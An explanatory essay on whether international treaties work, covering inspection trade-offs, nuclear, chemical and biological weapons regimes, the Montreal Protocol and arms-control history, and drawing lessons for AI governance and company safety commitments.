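Countries have made more than 250,000 treaties, and researchers have measured the effects of very few. For *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Hoffman, Baral and colleagues gathered 224 quantitative studies of treaties between more than two countries. Only about 82 studies reported results in enough detail to combine, and the team analysed 53 treaties, according to one of the researchers in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work*.

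The treaties studied covered six fields: the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues, security, and trade and finance. Only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. In the other five fields, the combined results showed no significant benefit, and some treaties may have done harm. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, including an increase in child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit and face few consequences for ignoring them.

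The researchers also compared four treaty features: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency, and enforcement measures such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement was associated with better results. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that a new treaty without enforcement is unlikely to be worth the effort. If they are right, an AI treaty that only required governments to publish reports would probably achieve little.

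*International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, the team's published protocol, shows that the plan to examine enforcement predated any results, so the team did not pick out the pattern afterwards. But the finding is a correlation, and governments accept penalties most readily when they expect to comply anyway. The lack of a measurable benefit is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because nearly every state has joined the main weapons treaties, leaving few outsiders for comparison, and weapons that nobody built are hard to count.

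Treaties negotiated by fewer countries tended to have larger effects. Poirier and Hoffman think this may be because a large group has to weaken a text until everyone accepts it. That would favour starting an AI agreement among the few states with frontier developers, although it would not constrain the states left out.

### Why rivals rarely accept inspections

Penalties are useful only if someone can find out who has broken the rules. Rivals seldom agree to limit weapons, even though an agreement would save both sides the cost of an arms race. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), the political scientists Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse because inspectors would learn too much. For example, someone who checks a military base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. Coe and Vaynman consider the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret,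 incomplete because a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors in.

In their model, one state could secretly build a weapon. Its rival watches for this and rewards it for holding back. The first state's decision depends on six quantities, and the numbers here are invented:

- k is the cost of trying to build the weapon for one round. Here it is 1.
- λ (lambda) is the chance that the attempt succeeds in that round. Here it is 0.2.
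- G is how much better off the state is with the weapon than under its rival's punishment. Here it is 60.
- S is the most that the rival can offer as a reward for complying. Here it is 20.
- δ is the discount factor, 0.9 as in the earlier game.
- τ (tau) is the chance that monitoring exposes an attempt before it succeeds.

A state that cheats loses the reward either when the finished weapon becomes known or when monitors discover the attempt first. It therefore complies when

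δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

With these numbers, monitoring has to expose at least 43% of unfinished attempts (τ ≥ 0.43). If the weapon took longer to build and λ fell to 0.1, exposing 16% of them would be enough. Slow projects are easier to limit because there is more time to notice them.

Inspections make a state more open, but they also reveal its weaknesses. Beyond a certain level of openness, the inspecting state would gain more by attacking, or by building up its own forces, than by keeping the agreement. The two states can agree only if the inspected state can safely allow enough openness to deter cheating. In the model, a deal would always be possible if inspectors learned only whether the state was complying, however tempting the weapon.

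Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but Saddam Hussein's government went on obstructing inspectors. Almost all the visits it blocked involved Saddam's palaces or the agency that guarded him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

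American forces captured recordings of Saddam's meetings that support this account of his motives. It is harder to show that safer inspections would have prevented the war, since Saddam planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended and the United States was already trying to overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman also find the trade-off in negotiations between the world wars and during the Cold War. It was clearly common, but other obstacles may have mattered as much.

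Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that meaningful limits are impossible because the United States wants stability while its adversaries want to overturn the existing order. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, adds that Washington is reluctant to act when a rival cheats because it wants to protect the agreement. Coe and Vaynman would reply that even enemies save money by agreeing to limits they can check. The United States and the Soviet Union signed several such agreements, so hostility alone does not rule them out. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues more modestly that rivals must be willing to negotiate before the details of enforcement matter.

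Inspection is especially difficult for dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military uses. Later research on 24 military technologies found that the difficulty depends on how easily an outsider can tell a military use from a civilian one, and on how widely armies and businesses use the technology. Wide use matters because inspectors then see many secrets unrelated to the agreement.

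| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles: states have several ways to check limits | Aircraft and warships: states rely on spying or limited access |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: states can accept intensive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and space weapons: almost no agreements |

AI seems to belong with drones and cyber weapons, because the same model can help a hospital or an army and companies use AI in almost every industry. Training a frontier model, however, is a narrower activity that needs large buildings full of specialised chips, so governments may find it easier to limit how companies train the largest models than to limit what people do with them.

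### The Baruch Plan

Governments first tried to control nuclear technology in 1946, less than a year after the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In March, an American committee advised by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run its most dangerous nuclear plants. Inspection would have been fairly simple, because any government that merely had a dangerous plant would have been breaking the rules. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the plan relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment.

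Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations, added swift penalties for violators and insisted that no state should be able to escape them by using its Security Council veto. On 14 June he told the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005).

The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on whether international control or disarmament should come first. Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would give up its bombs only after international control was working. The Soviet Union would have had to open its mines and factories to foreigners while its rival still had the only nuclear weapons. *You Need to Know About the Baruch Plan*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, calls the American commitment to disarm a "pinky promise". Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei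 Gromyko proposed that states ban and destroy nuclear weapons first and settle the controls afterwards. The United States would then have lost its bombs before anyone could check that the Soviet Union was not building its own.

Baruch's penalties may have made agreement even harder. Hoffman and colleagues found that treaties with enforcement work better, but a government that expects to be outvoted has good reason not to sign one, and the Soviet Union was usually in the minority at the UN. In December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent.

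Different terms might not have saved the Baruch Plan, the American proposal for international control of atomic energy. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) calls its failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. The two governments had conflicting interests around the world, and their distrust of each other had been growing since early 1945. The Soviet Union had sped up its own bomb project after Hiroshima, and the American administration had lost whatever hope it had of an agreement by the middle of 1946, around the time Baruch presented the plan. Negotiations continued until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

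Governments controlled nuclear technology, so companies could not have restrained themselves. Physicists, however, had tried to restrain their own work. In early 1939 Leo Szilard asked colleagues to stop publishing research that might lead to a bomb, but a team in Paris published its results anyway. American scientists agreed to withhold such papers in 1940. Two years later the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the Americans had stopped publishing, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin urging him to build a bomb.

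### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

After this failure, states agreed to more modest arrangements. In 1957 they founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to promote peaceful nuclear power and check that countries did not divert material to weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, let the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China keep their nuclear weapons, although they promised to negotiate disarmament in good faith. Other members promised never to acquire such weapons and to accept IAEA inspections, in return for a share in civilian nuclear technology.

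Commercial competition was an obstacle in negotiating the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. West Germany and Japan worried that inspectors would expose their companies' industrial secrets, while American and British companies would escape inspection because their countries already had the bomb. President Lyndon Johnson answered part of this complaint in 1967 by offering to open American civilian nuclear plants to inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Negotiators also agreed that inspectors would concentrate on key points in a plant, which reduced what they could learn about the rest. An AI agreement would raise similar worries, because a developer's most valuable secrets are in the systems that an inspector would need to examine.

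The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has almost 190 members today. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them now. The treaty is only part of the reason, because some countries held back under American pressure or relied on American protection. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them before it joined the treaty in 1991.

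States changed the nuclear rules when they found gaps in them. In 1974 India, which had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets common conditions on nuclear sales. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq, an NPT member, had been working on a bomb at undeclared sites. In 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors more information and wider access, but each country decides whether to accept it.

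The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets members withdraw on three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later, and UN sanctions did not make it disarm. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from one of its main export conditions, partly because the United States wanted a closer partnership with India. Rules that governments enforce together can therefore weaken under competitive pressure, much as company rules can.

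Iran's separate 2015 nuclear deal shows two other risks. Inspectors had extensive access to reactors and enrichment plants but less access to military bases. Coe and Vaynman defend this gap, arguing that easy access to the bases would have given the United States useful targets for a future attack, so Iran would probably have refused any deal that required it. The agreement also depended on who was in office in the United States. Trump withdrew the country in 2018, although inspectors had reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, and Iran began to exceed them the next year. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran suspended its cooperation with the IAEA.

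Critics disagree about who has weakened the weapons treaties most. The National Institute for Public Policy argues that Washington keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. IEER, an American research group that favours disarmament, blames Washington's own policies in its factsheet *Multilateral Treaties Are Fundamental Tools for Protecting Global Security*. The record includes examples of both. Even so, the NPT has withstood changes of leadership better than the Iran deal did, perhaps because nearly every government would object if a major member left.

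### Biological and chemical weapons

President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, before any treaty required it. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans the development, production and storage of biological weapons but has no inspectors. A member that suspects cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the accused country may have a veto.

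The Soviet Union was one of the three depositaries of the Biological Weapons Convention, along with the United States and Britain, and broke it from the start. Its secret biological weapons programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and it was 1992 before Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the military had caused the outbreak.

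Ken Alibek, a senior manager of the Soviet programme who later moved to the United States, wrote that he had assumed the Americans were cheating too. They had closed their programme, but without inspections he had no reliable way to know. His account suggests that states, like Company A in the earlier game, can drop a safeguard because they wrongly suspect the other side, although the Soviet government might have cheated even if it had trusted the Americans.

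Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent more than six years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials said it would not catch cheats and would put military and commercial secrets at risk. Drug companies had also objected to inspections that might reveal their research. The problem is partly technical, since a laboratory can grow a dangerous microbe from a tiny sample with ordinary equipment and clean up before an inspector arrives.

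The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 requires its members to declare their chemical weapons and destroy them while inspectors watch. Inspectors also visit ordinary chemical plants, because many ingredients of chemical weapons have peaceful uses. One chemical used to make mustard gas, for example, is also an ingredient of ballpoint ink. By July 2023, inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes.

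The American trade association behind Responsible Care helped design the inspections, and its members let negotiators try them out at working plants. The final rules let a company cover sensitive equipment or limit what an inspector sees if it shows in another way that it makes no weapons. This eased the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. Like AI, chemicals are widespread and hard to sort into civilian and military uses, so the treaty is also encouraging for anyone who hopes to inspect AI.

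Chemical companies had good reasons to support the Chemical Weapons Convention. In the late 1980s the press discovered that West German companies had helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant, and the industry wanted to avoid another scandal. The treaty also restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that don't join. When the US Senate was deciding whether to approve it in 1997, the Chemical Manufacturers Association warned that staying out could cost American companies as much as $600 million a year in exports. Few companies made much money from the restricted chemicals, so complying meant giving up little.

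The Chemical Weapons Convention did not stop Syria from using chemical weapons. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals for destruction. International investigators later concluded that its air force had since attacked civilians with sarin and chlorine. Members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, a mild penalty. They have also been reluctant to use the treaty's strongest tool, the right to demand a short-notice inspection of another member, and none did so in its first 25 years.

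### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases were destroying the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. The American company DuPont, the largest producer, disputed the evidence, but in 1975 it promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they harmed health by damaging the ozone layer.

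Some companies acted early. S. C. Johnson, which made household sprays, stopped using CFCs in its American products in 1975, and customers pressed its competitors to do the same. The US government banned most CFC sprays three years later. These companies gave up little, because cheap alternatives were available and they could advertise the change on the can. Refrigerators were harder because nobody yet sold a good substitute for the gas inside them.

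DuPont looked for substitutes for CFCs in the 1970s but largely stopped in the early 1980s, when new regulation seemed unlikely. It resumed its research and supported an international limit in 1986, after British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica and the US government began to push for a treaty. DuPont's efforts rose and fell with the threat of regulation, as the theory that companies regulate themselves to avoid the law would predict. However, the evidence of harm was also growing.

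DuPont preferred a treaty limiting CFCs to a purely American law, which would have helped its European competitors. Similarly, in the game between Company A and Company B, each would be happy to keep its safeguard if it knew that the other had to keep it too. DuPont also stood to profit from substitutes, which would sell for more than CFCs and which few rivals could make. Historians disagree about whether this profit drove the company's decision or only made it easier.

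According to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*, 24 countries negotiated the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It required developed countries to halve their CFC use over about a decade. As late as March 1988, DuPont's chairman told three US senators that the science did not justify dramatic cuts. Less than two weeks later, a large scientific review reported its findings, and within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. The company kept its 1975 promise, but only after 13 years, by which time its main competitors' governments had signed the protocol.

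The Montreal Protocol gave countries strong reasons to join. Members could not import CFCs from countries outside it, and later could not buy certain products containing them, so a country that stayed out lost customers. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply. From 1991 a fund paid much of the cost of converting their factories, which helped bring in China and India. Developed countries ended CFC production by 1995 and the rest of the world by 2010, with a few exemptions. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

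Cheating was fairly easy to detect. In 2018 scientists noticed that the amount of one banned CFC in the air was falling more slowly than expected. They traced much of the extra pollution to eastern China using measurements taken outside the country, so they didn't need to enter factories or learn their secrets. The Chinese government then acted against illegal producers, and emissions dropped again.

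The Montreal Protocol was exceptionally successful. The world has phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances, according to *Lessons for COP30*, an article that considers most other environmental treaties weak. This is consistent with Hoffman and colleagues' finding, which was an average. The protocol also used trade penalties and was negotiated by a fairly small group, two features they found in effective treaties.

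### Did companies act before governments made them?

| Agreement | Parties | Verification | Penalty | Industry's role | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan (1946) | None; 12 states negotiated | International ownership and inspection | Swift punishment with no veto | Little, as governments ran nuclear work | Failed, and an arms race followed |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1970) | Almost 190 | IAEA inspections, stricter since 1997 | Sanctions through the Security Council | Wanted its secrets protected | Still in force, but North Korea left and others cheated |
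| Biological Weapons Convention (1975) | Almost 190 | None | Complaint to the Security Council | Drug companies resisted inspections | Still in force, but the Soviet Union cheated for years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1997) | 193 | Inspection of military sites and chemical plants | Trade limits and loss of rights | Helped design and test inspections | Declared stockpiles destroyed, but Syria cheated |
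| Montreal Protocol (1989) | 198 | National reports and air measurements | Trade limits and loss of rights | Opposed limits, then supported them | 98% of the substances phased out |

The dates in the table, apart from that of the Baruch Plan, are the years when the agreements took effect.

Companies usually accepted costly restraints alongside binding rules or after them. Chemical companies worked on inspections while governments were negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention. DuPont said it would stop making CFCs six months after the Montreal Protocol was signed. The main exporters of nuclear reactors adopted a voluntary code of conduct in 2011, more than forty years after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect. DNA suppliers founded their screening consortium 34 years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect.

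The makers of spray cans are the main exception, and they had a cheap alternative and customers who noticed the change. Even so, they showed that part of the industry could manage without CFCs, which made later rules easier to defend. Early promises by AI companies can help in the same way if they show that outside testing or secure storage of model weights is practical. But DuPont's 1975 pledge also gave the company a reason to tell regulators that they could wait.

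### How far these cases apply to AI

Five cases cannot prove a general rule, and these five are well known because they succeeded or failed conspicuously. Outcomes are also easy to explain afterwards. If the Montreal Protocol had collapsed, historians might now blame the cost of replacing every refrigerator. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the Baruch Plan is a single observation, which one large shock could have changed. They recommend studying how people made decisions at each stage rather than drawing a lesson from the result.

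Governments may also have signed the most successful agreements because they had little to lose. Military commanders found biological weapons unreliable, and the great powers could manage without chemical ones because they had nuclear weapons, which they kept. Many leaders in Washington and Beijing regard AI as essential to both military power and economic growth, so they would have far more to give up. New gases could also replace CFCs, but no safer substitute for frontier models is on the market.

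Other differences make AI harder to control than nuclear technology was. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that private companies lead AI development and already sell AI widely, while governments ran nuclear research in its early decades. Outsiders can detect a nuclear test more easily than a dangerous training run. A country gains less from extra nuclear weapons once it has enough to retaliate after any attack, but there is no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful.

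People in 1946 had also seen nuclear weapons destroy Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The AI incidents of summer 2026 alarmed governments but caused far less harm. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* reprints Zaidi and Dafoe's finding that officials take radical proposals more seriously when a technology is spectacularly disruptive and when world politics seems to be in crisis. But the support they found was often cynical or short-lived, so interest after an accident might fade before it produces a treaty.

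AI may be easier to control in some ways. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) notes that many steps in making advanced AI chips depend on only one to three companies, while each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. He proposes that countries should be able to import the best chips only if they accept international safeguards. Like the Montreal Protocol, this would use trade as leverage over countries that refused. Belfield acknowledges that the idea depends on frontier models continuing to need enormous computing power. It would be much less useful if developers could train equally dangerous models with fewer chips or in scattered locations.

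A more general problem is that treaties are slow. The NPT took effect 25 years after Hiroshima, and governments negotiated the Montreal Protocol 13 years after the first warning about CFCs. Frontier developers release new models every few months, so an AI treaty could be out of date before enough countries had ratified it. The Montreal Protocol partly addresses this problem by letting two-thirds of its members vote to tighten the limits on substances it already covers. The result binds even those who voted against, and members have used this power several times. The Chemical Weapons Convention also has a quick procedure for updating its list of restricted chemicals, but members did not use it to add a new group of nerve agents until 2019, after Britain had accused Russia of using one of them in an attempted murder in Salisbury, England.

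## Does it matter whether two powers compete or many?

Political scientists have argued since the 1960s about whether war is less likely when two powers dominate (bipolarity) or when several do (multipolarity). Much of the argument concerns how closely rivals watch one another, which also affects whether they keep an agreement.

### Waltz against Deutsch and Singer

Kenneth Waltz argued in 1964 that peace is more stable with two great powers than with several. He reasoned that the United States and the Soviet Union could each survive a nuclear attack and strike back, so neither dared to start a war. Each was also strong enough to restrain its own allies, as the United States did when it made Britain and France withdraw from the Suez Canal in 1956. Leaders who have to watch several rivals are more likely to misjudge one, because uncertainty about how strong states are multiplies as their number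 grows (Waltz 2000).

Deutsch and Singer (1964) expected the opposite, that wars would become rarer and less intense as the number of powers grew from two to many. Wayman's *Bipolarity and War* gives their two reasons. First, hostility builds up between two powers because every dispute is with the same opponent, while among several powers an opponent on one issue may be an ally on another. Second, a government has limited attention, so it reacts less strongly to each rival when it has more of them.

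Suppose one state builds ten missiles, and a rival that watches nobody else builds eight in reply. In a world of five powers, each of the other four gives that state about a quarter of its attention and builds only two, so the arms race slows. But the four together still build eight, so the first state is no safer if they are all allied against it.

Wayman therefore separated the distribution of power from the pattern of alliances. Using data on the major powers from 1816 to 1965, he found that wars were smaller when two states held most of the power. In the twentieth century, war was more likely when states were split into two hostile blocs, but the nineteenth century did not fit the pattern. His results suggest that the safest arrangement may be two dominant powers and many countries on good terms with both.

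The evidence on either side is thin. The Stimson Center's *Assumption Testing* (2023), a review by an American think tank, points out that nuclear weapons may have kept the superpowers from fighting each other regardless of how many powers there were. Scholars also disagree on how to count powers. Three analyses classified the world of 1919 in three different ways.

Both arguments have implications for safety agreements, though neither side was writing about them. If Waltz was right, two parties should keep an agreement better, because each can concentrate its inspectors and spies on the other and knows whom to blame for a breach. Several parties should find it easier to reach an agreement if Deutsch and Singer were right, because they are less hostile and a neutral state can mediate. But each party would also have to divide its attention among the others, which slows an arms race but makes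 cheating easier to miss.

### The arithmetic of more parties

A group of n parties has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and in each pair one side might cheat the other. The number of relationships to monitor therefore rises from one with two parties to ten with five. If each party independently complies with probability 0.9, the chance that all n comply is 0.9ⁿ.

| Parties | Relationships to monitor | Chance that all comply |
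|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 81% |
| 3 | 3 | 73% |
| 5 | 10 | 59% |
| 6, as in the White House Accord | 15 | 53% |
| 10 | 45 | 35% |

Each of five parties would have to comply with probability 0.96 for the group to be as reliable as two parties that each comply with probability 0.9. The gap widens with time. If the 0.9 applies to each year separately, two parties have a 35% chance of going five years without a breach, and five parties have a 7% chance.

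Parties rarely decide independently, however, because one defection encourages others. If five parties decide independently, the chance that all of them drop the safeguard is 1 in 100,000. If everyone drops it as soon as one party does, the chance is 41%. For two parties, the chance rises from 1% to 19%, so defection that spreads is worse for a larger group.

Parties can also influence one another for the better. If the same law or insurer puts pressure on all five, they may comply together, and the chance that all five do could rise to as much as 90%. Two parties would gain less from this shared pressure, because the chance that both comply is already 81% without it, compared with 59% for all five.

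The calculation also assumes that one breach ruins the agreement. By the same arithmetic, the chance that all of the roughly 190 members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty comply would be about two in a billion, yet the treaty has survived North Korea's departure. A large agreement can last if it still benefits its members when a few of them cheat, though losing one of the strongest members does more damage than losing a minor one.

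### Five navies and one treaty

In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty to stop a race to build battleships. For every five tons of battleship the United States or Britain could keep, Japan could keep three, and France and Italy 1.75 each. Japan had wanted a higher share, but American codebreakers were reading its diplomats' telegrams and knew it would settle for less.

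The treaty worked for battleships. The powers scrapped old ships, cancelled new ones and mostly stopped building for years. But it limited the size of cruisers, a smaller type of warship, and not their number, so the navies began to compete in cruisers instead. Talks to close this gap failed in 1927. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, limited cruisers for the United States, Britain and Japan, but the other two of the five powers, France and Italy, stayed out of that part because France would not accept equality with Italy.

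The Washington treaty had no inspectors. In 1936 an Italian cruiser damaged by an explosion went to Gibraltar for repairs, and the British discovered that it was well over the weight limit. By then the treaty was already ending. Many Japanese officers resented their country's smaller share, and in December 1934 Japan had given the required two years' notice. The limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

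The United States, Britain and France agreed on a replacement treaty that let them relax its limits if other countries built bigger ships. In 1938, suspecting that Japan was exceeding the 35,000-ton limit on battleships, they used this clause to raise it to 45,000 tons. Japan was in fact building battleships of more than 60,000 tons. The clause kept the treaty in force on paper but weakened its limits. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar clause about rivals' safeguards.

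The number of parties made the cruiser talks harder, but Japan was also building an empire in China and would probably have abandoned even a treaty with the United States alone.

### Two superpowers and a third outside

The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first limits on long-range nuclear weapons in 1972, after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The SALT I agreement froze the number of missile launchers, which each side could count by satellite. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of the same year restricted defences against missiles, since a country that faces better defences will want more missiles to get through them. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 went further and banned a whole class of ground-launched missiles, and the two sides destroyed almost 2,700 of them with inspectors present.

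SALT I did not limit warheads, so both countries fitted several to each missile. Two rivals will also compete in whatever an agreement leaves out, so having five parties does not fully explain the cruiser race of the 1920s. AI companies could likewise compete in how they use models internally if a rule covered only the models' release.

| Agreement | Main parties | In force | How it ended | Role of outsiders |
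|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Five | 1923–1936 | Japan gave notice | Small |
| ABM Treaty | Two | 1972–2002 | The United States withdrew | Washington feared missiles from states such as North Korea |
| INF Treaty | Two | 1988–2019 | The United States withdrew, accusing Russia of cheating | China was free to build the banned missiles |
| New START | Two | 2011–2026 | It expired | Washington wanted China to join |

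The ABM and INF treaties each lasted about 30 years, more than twice as long as the naval treaty, but New START lasted only two years longer than the naval treaty. Defection also spread from one agreement to another. The day after the United States left the ABM Treaty, Russia abandoned START II, a separate warhead treaty that had not yet taken effect.

New START allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation but promised to respect the limits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the world's two largest nuclear arsenals without an agreed cap for the first time in more than half a century.

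President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year, but Trump turned him down. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official in charge of arms control, told a conference in Geneva that "a bilateral treaty with only one nuclear power is simply inappropriate" (quoted in IBC World News, *U.S. Calls for New Nuclear Arms Control Treaty*, 2026). The United States now wants to deter Russia and China together, so equality with Russia alone is less attractive.

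A third power makes it hard to find limits that satisfy everyone. Two rivals can both accept equality, but three cannot each be as strong as the other two combined. If the United States and Russia have 1,500 warheads each and China has 500, the United States needs 2,000 to match the other two combined. If Russia then builds up to 2,000 to match the United States, the United States needs 2,500.

China sees no reason to join yet. It has an estimated 620 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). *Trump urges new nuclear treaty after Russia agreement ends* (Tandon, 2026) reports an estimate that China has added about 100 warheads a year since 2023. At that rate, China would need about nine more years to own as many warheads as New START allowed the United States and Russia each to deploy.

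China's absence was therefore a reason to want a new treaty, but a weak reason to refuse one more year of the old limits. The agreement was already failing because Russia was fighting in Ukraine, inspections had stopped and each side distrusted the other. A government that wants to escape a limit can also use an outsider as an excuse. AI companies may be tempted to do the same, since a competitor that is far behind but catching up gives them a reason to drop a safeguard well before it overtakes them.

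In February the Kremlin said that Russia and the United States agreed on the need to start new arms talks quickly, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). On 19 November Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and issued a declaration promising a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable, and Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). By December the United States had not begun negotiations with either Russia or China, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

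The Arms Control Association, which campaigns for disarmament, notes that the three countries have discussed nuclear matters with Britain and France since 2010 without tangible results on arms control. The Shenzhen declaration also left out AI, as Newsbomb noted in *«Ένας πυρηνικός πόλεμος δεν πρέπει να διεξαχθεί»* (2026), although Trump said he and Xi had agreed in their separate meeting that guardrails were good.

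### Which order is AI in?

Frontier AI is close to bipolar. Stanford University's AI Index counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and three from European ones. The American lead in computing power is larger. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in its dataset and China about 15%. The dataset covered only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, and both sets of figures are more than a year old, so they are better evidence of the ranking than of the exact shares today.

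The American lead in models is much shorter than these figures suggest. In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. On its index, which combines many tests, the gap was about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was three months, too close to show a clear trend.

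The lag varies with the task. On a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, open-weight models were about seven months behind, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Developers can train their models for well-known public tests, which may make the gap look smaller than it is. Private tests have shown a gap nearly twice as large. But the followers are good enough to compete for customers. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic's revenue grow quickly.

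A developer with a four-month lead uses up about a quarter of it by waiting thirty days for outside testers, and would fall well behind if it paused for a year while its followers kept their pace. But the followers might slow down too, because some of them improve their models through distillation, which means training them on the answers of more advanced models. Nobody has tested this, because the pauses of summer 2026 were too short and covered too few companies.

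AI looks more multipolar further down the supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory they need. China has leverage too, and in 2025 it restricted exports of rare-earth metals, which chipmakers and many other manufacturers use. The countries that control these supplies can slow another country's AI industry, but none of the smaller ones can easily build a complete industry alone. The larger powers also pressure them. For example, the Dutch government has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China at the US government's urging.

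Other powers have different strengths. The EU can set conditions for selling to its large market. The Gulf states have money and energy for data centres but need American permission to buy the best chips. India has many engineers and a huge number of users, but no frontier developer. The Stimson Center describes world politics as "unbalanced multipolarity", in which the United States and China lead but several second-rank powers also matter. This also describes AI, though the gap between the two leaders and the rest is especially wide in frontier models.

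In Wayman's terms, the question is whether these middle powers keep good relations with both sides or join a bloc. There are signs of blocs forming. G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates, agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. If other countries have to make the same choice, fewer will be left to mediate between Washington and Beijing or to host inspectors that both sides trust.

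### Are companies powers in their own right?

The political scientist Ian Bremmer argued in "The Technopolar Moment" (2021) that the largest technology companies had become geopolitical actors because they control the digital world that people and governments depend on. The next year, a private citizen, Elon Musk, refused Ukraine's request to extend his Starlink satellite internet service to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. Companies also own most of the computing power in AI supercomputers. Pilz and colleagues found that their share rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025.

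Governments can still overrule companies. In 2020 Chinese regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group from selling shares to the public, days before what would have been the largest such sale in history. American sanctions cut Huawei off from the best chips, and Nvidia cannot legally sell its most advanced products to China without a licence. AI companies are powerful mainly where governments have chosen not to act. They decide how to test a model and when to release it, and they often know more than officials about what it can do. But a government could take over those decisions, at least for companies on its own territory.

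### What each picture means for company rules

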